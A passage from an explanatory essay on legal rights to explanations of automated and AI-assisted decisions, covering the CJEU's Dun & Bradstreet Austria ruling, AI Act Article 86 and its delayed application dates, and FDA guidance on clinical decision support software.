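In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this information has to include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. She asked how the assessment had reached this result. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision thought Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligations.

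Another Austrian court then appointed an expert, who said that CK needed the formula, her data, the value the company gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

Instead of adopting this list, the CJEU ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. For a credit profile, the court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could give its borrower this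 information by rerunning the model on altered copies of her record.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, and CK's case shows why someone has to be able to check it. What the company told her didn't match the result the phone company had used. But a short explanation may leave out what a person would need to detect such a mismatch. The ruling partly addresses this by requiring a company that claims the information contains trade secrets to show it to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Under the ruling, EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

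The CJEU's reasoning is close to the argument from contestability. The court held that people can't make full use of the right to contest an automated decision unless they can understand the reasons for it. The same reasoning would seem to apply to decisions in which a person takes part, but Article 22 doesn't cover those. A bank might therefore avoid the duty to explain by adding a loan officer who approves whatever the model recommends. An earlier CJEU ruling, about the credit agency SCHUFA, makes this harder. A credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Decisions that a loan officer makes using her own judgment still fall outside Article 22.

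### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so the right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This could help her even if nobody can explain the model, because the organisation has to account for its own decision.

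Article 86 applies to AI systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Most medical AI is high-risk under a different list, Annex I, because it is part of a regulated product. A borrower who is refused a loan may therefore have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the decision, while a patient whose doctor relied on an AI diagnosis may not.

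On paper, the right to explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable, but an amending law makes the date less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. But it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the right to explanation is in Chapter IX.

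A bank could still argue that the right has no effect yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. If no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027, Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A borrower could answer that Article 86 refers to the systems on the list, and credit scoring is already on it. The amended law doesn't settle which reading is right.

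Under the amended Article 111, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to organisations using high-risk systems from before the new date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the article could let a private bank use an old credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

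These problems with dates don't affect the GDPR right. Article 86 of the AI Act also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An essay from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. It probably matters most where a person made the decision with substantial help from a model and the GDPR right doesn't apply.

### What American regulators want doctors to see

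American rules on medical software are mostly about what the professional can check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress decided in 2016 that some software for supporting doctors' decisions isn't a device. To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, clinical guidelines or published studies.
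3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let her review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It isn't binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

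For Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers identify their sources and make them available, for instance by giving the date or version of a clinical guideline. Developers should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, even if it is complex or secret. The description should cover the general method, the data and clinical study results, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts from the record and say whether any expected information is missing. FDA adds that it helps if doctors can see how the software's logic applied to that patient, but none of these recommendations requires anyone to interpret a network's weights.

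Two of FDA's examples show how much can depend on the sources. One program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, and the other ranks depression treatments the same way. Both show the doctor which facts about the patient they used, and neither is for urgent decisions. The cancer program meets Criterion 4 because it also provides the full study reports, shows which studies best match the patient and includes the drugs' official warnings. The depression program leaves these out, so it is a device.

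Good training data don't make up for missing information either. In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails Criterion 4 because the doctor can't see which facts from the patient's record it considered, which key variables influenced the recommendation, or whether the developers kept their training and test data separate.

The hospital assistant that recommends a blood thinner might qualify. FDA says a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, a common kind of irregular heartbeat, would meet Criterion 3. It is less clear whether an assistant that names only one drug would meet it, though FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Two cited papers and a paragraph of reasoning wouldn't be enough for Criterion 4, because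 the doctor would also need the validation results and a description of the data. If the assistant attached the papers after writing its answer, they arguably aren't the basis of its recommendation. The guidance doesn't address this possibility, and it mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might describe.

### Whether the law chooses between grounds and validation

FDA expects validation results for both classes of software, the one that includes the cancer program and the one that includes the depression program. With exempt software, whose grounds must be reviewable, it is the doctor who has to judge those results.

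Classifying software as a device also doesn't guarantee that it will be tested in a trial on patients. The guidance leaves evidence requirements for devices to other rules. It mentions devices that need approval, devices whose makers only have to notify FDA before selling them, and devices that are exempt from advance review. FDA has decided not to enforce the requirements for now for some software that is technically a device.

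The exemption depends on what the software analyses as well as on whether a doctor can check the result. Software that uses a radiologist's written report can qualify, but software that analyses the scan itself can't, even if it explains its result perfectly. A program that measured a mole by a simple published rule would also be a device, because it analyses an image, even though a dermatologist could check the measurement with a ruler more easily than she could assess a clinical trial. The law is better read as letting a doctor's review replace some of FDA's oversight for certain kinds of software.

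That arrangement depends on the doctor having time. FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet Criterion 4, because a doctor probably couldn't review the basis of a recommendation before acting. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. FDA may not enforce its requirements for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it would regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A doctor choosing a blood thinner may have several days in a clinic but only minutes on an emergency ward.

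Even with enough time, doctors who are able to review a recommendation may not review it well. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study read the cited passages and still often abandoned correct answers. Criterion 4 is about what developers intend doctors to be able to do. The FDA says some developers may need to test this with users, but a test could show that doctors understand the screen without showing that they catch wrong recommendations.

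The guidance gives the patient no right to see any of this information. FDA treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device, even if it cites every source. A patient whose doctor uses exempt software has to rely on the doctor to check the sources and tell her what matters, including any reasons for the recommendation that she might want to dispute.
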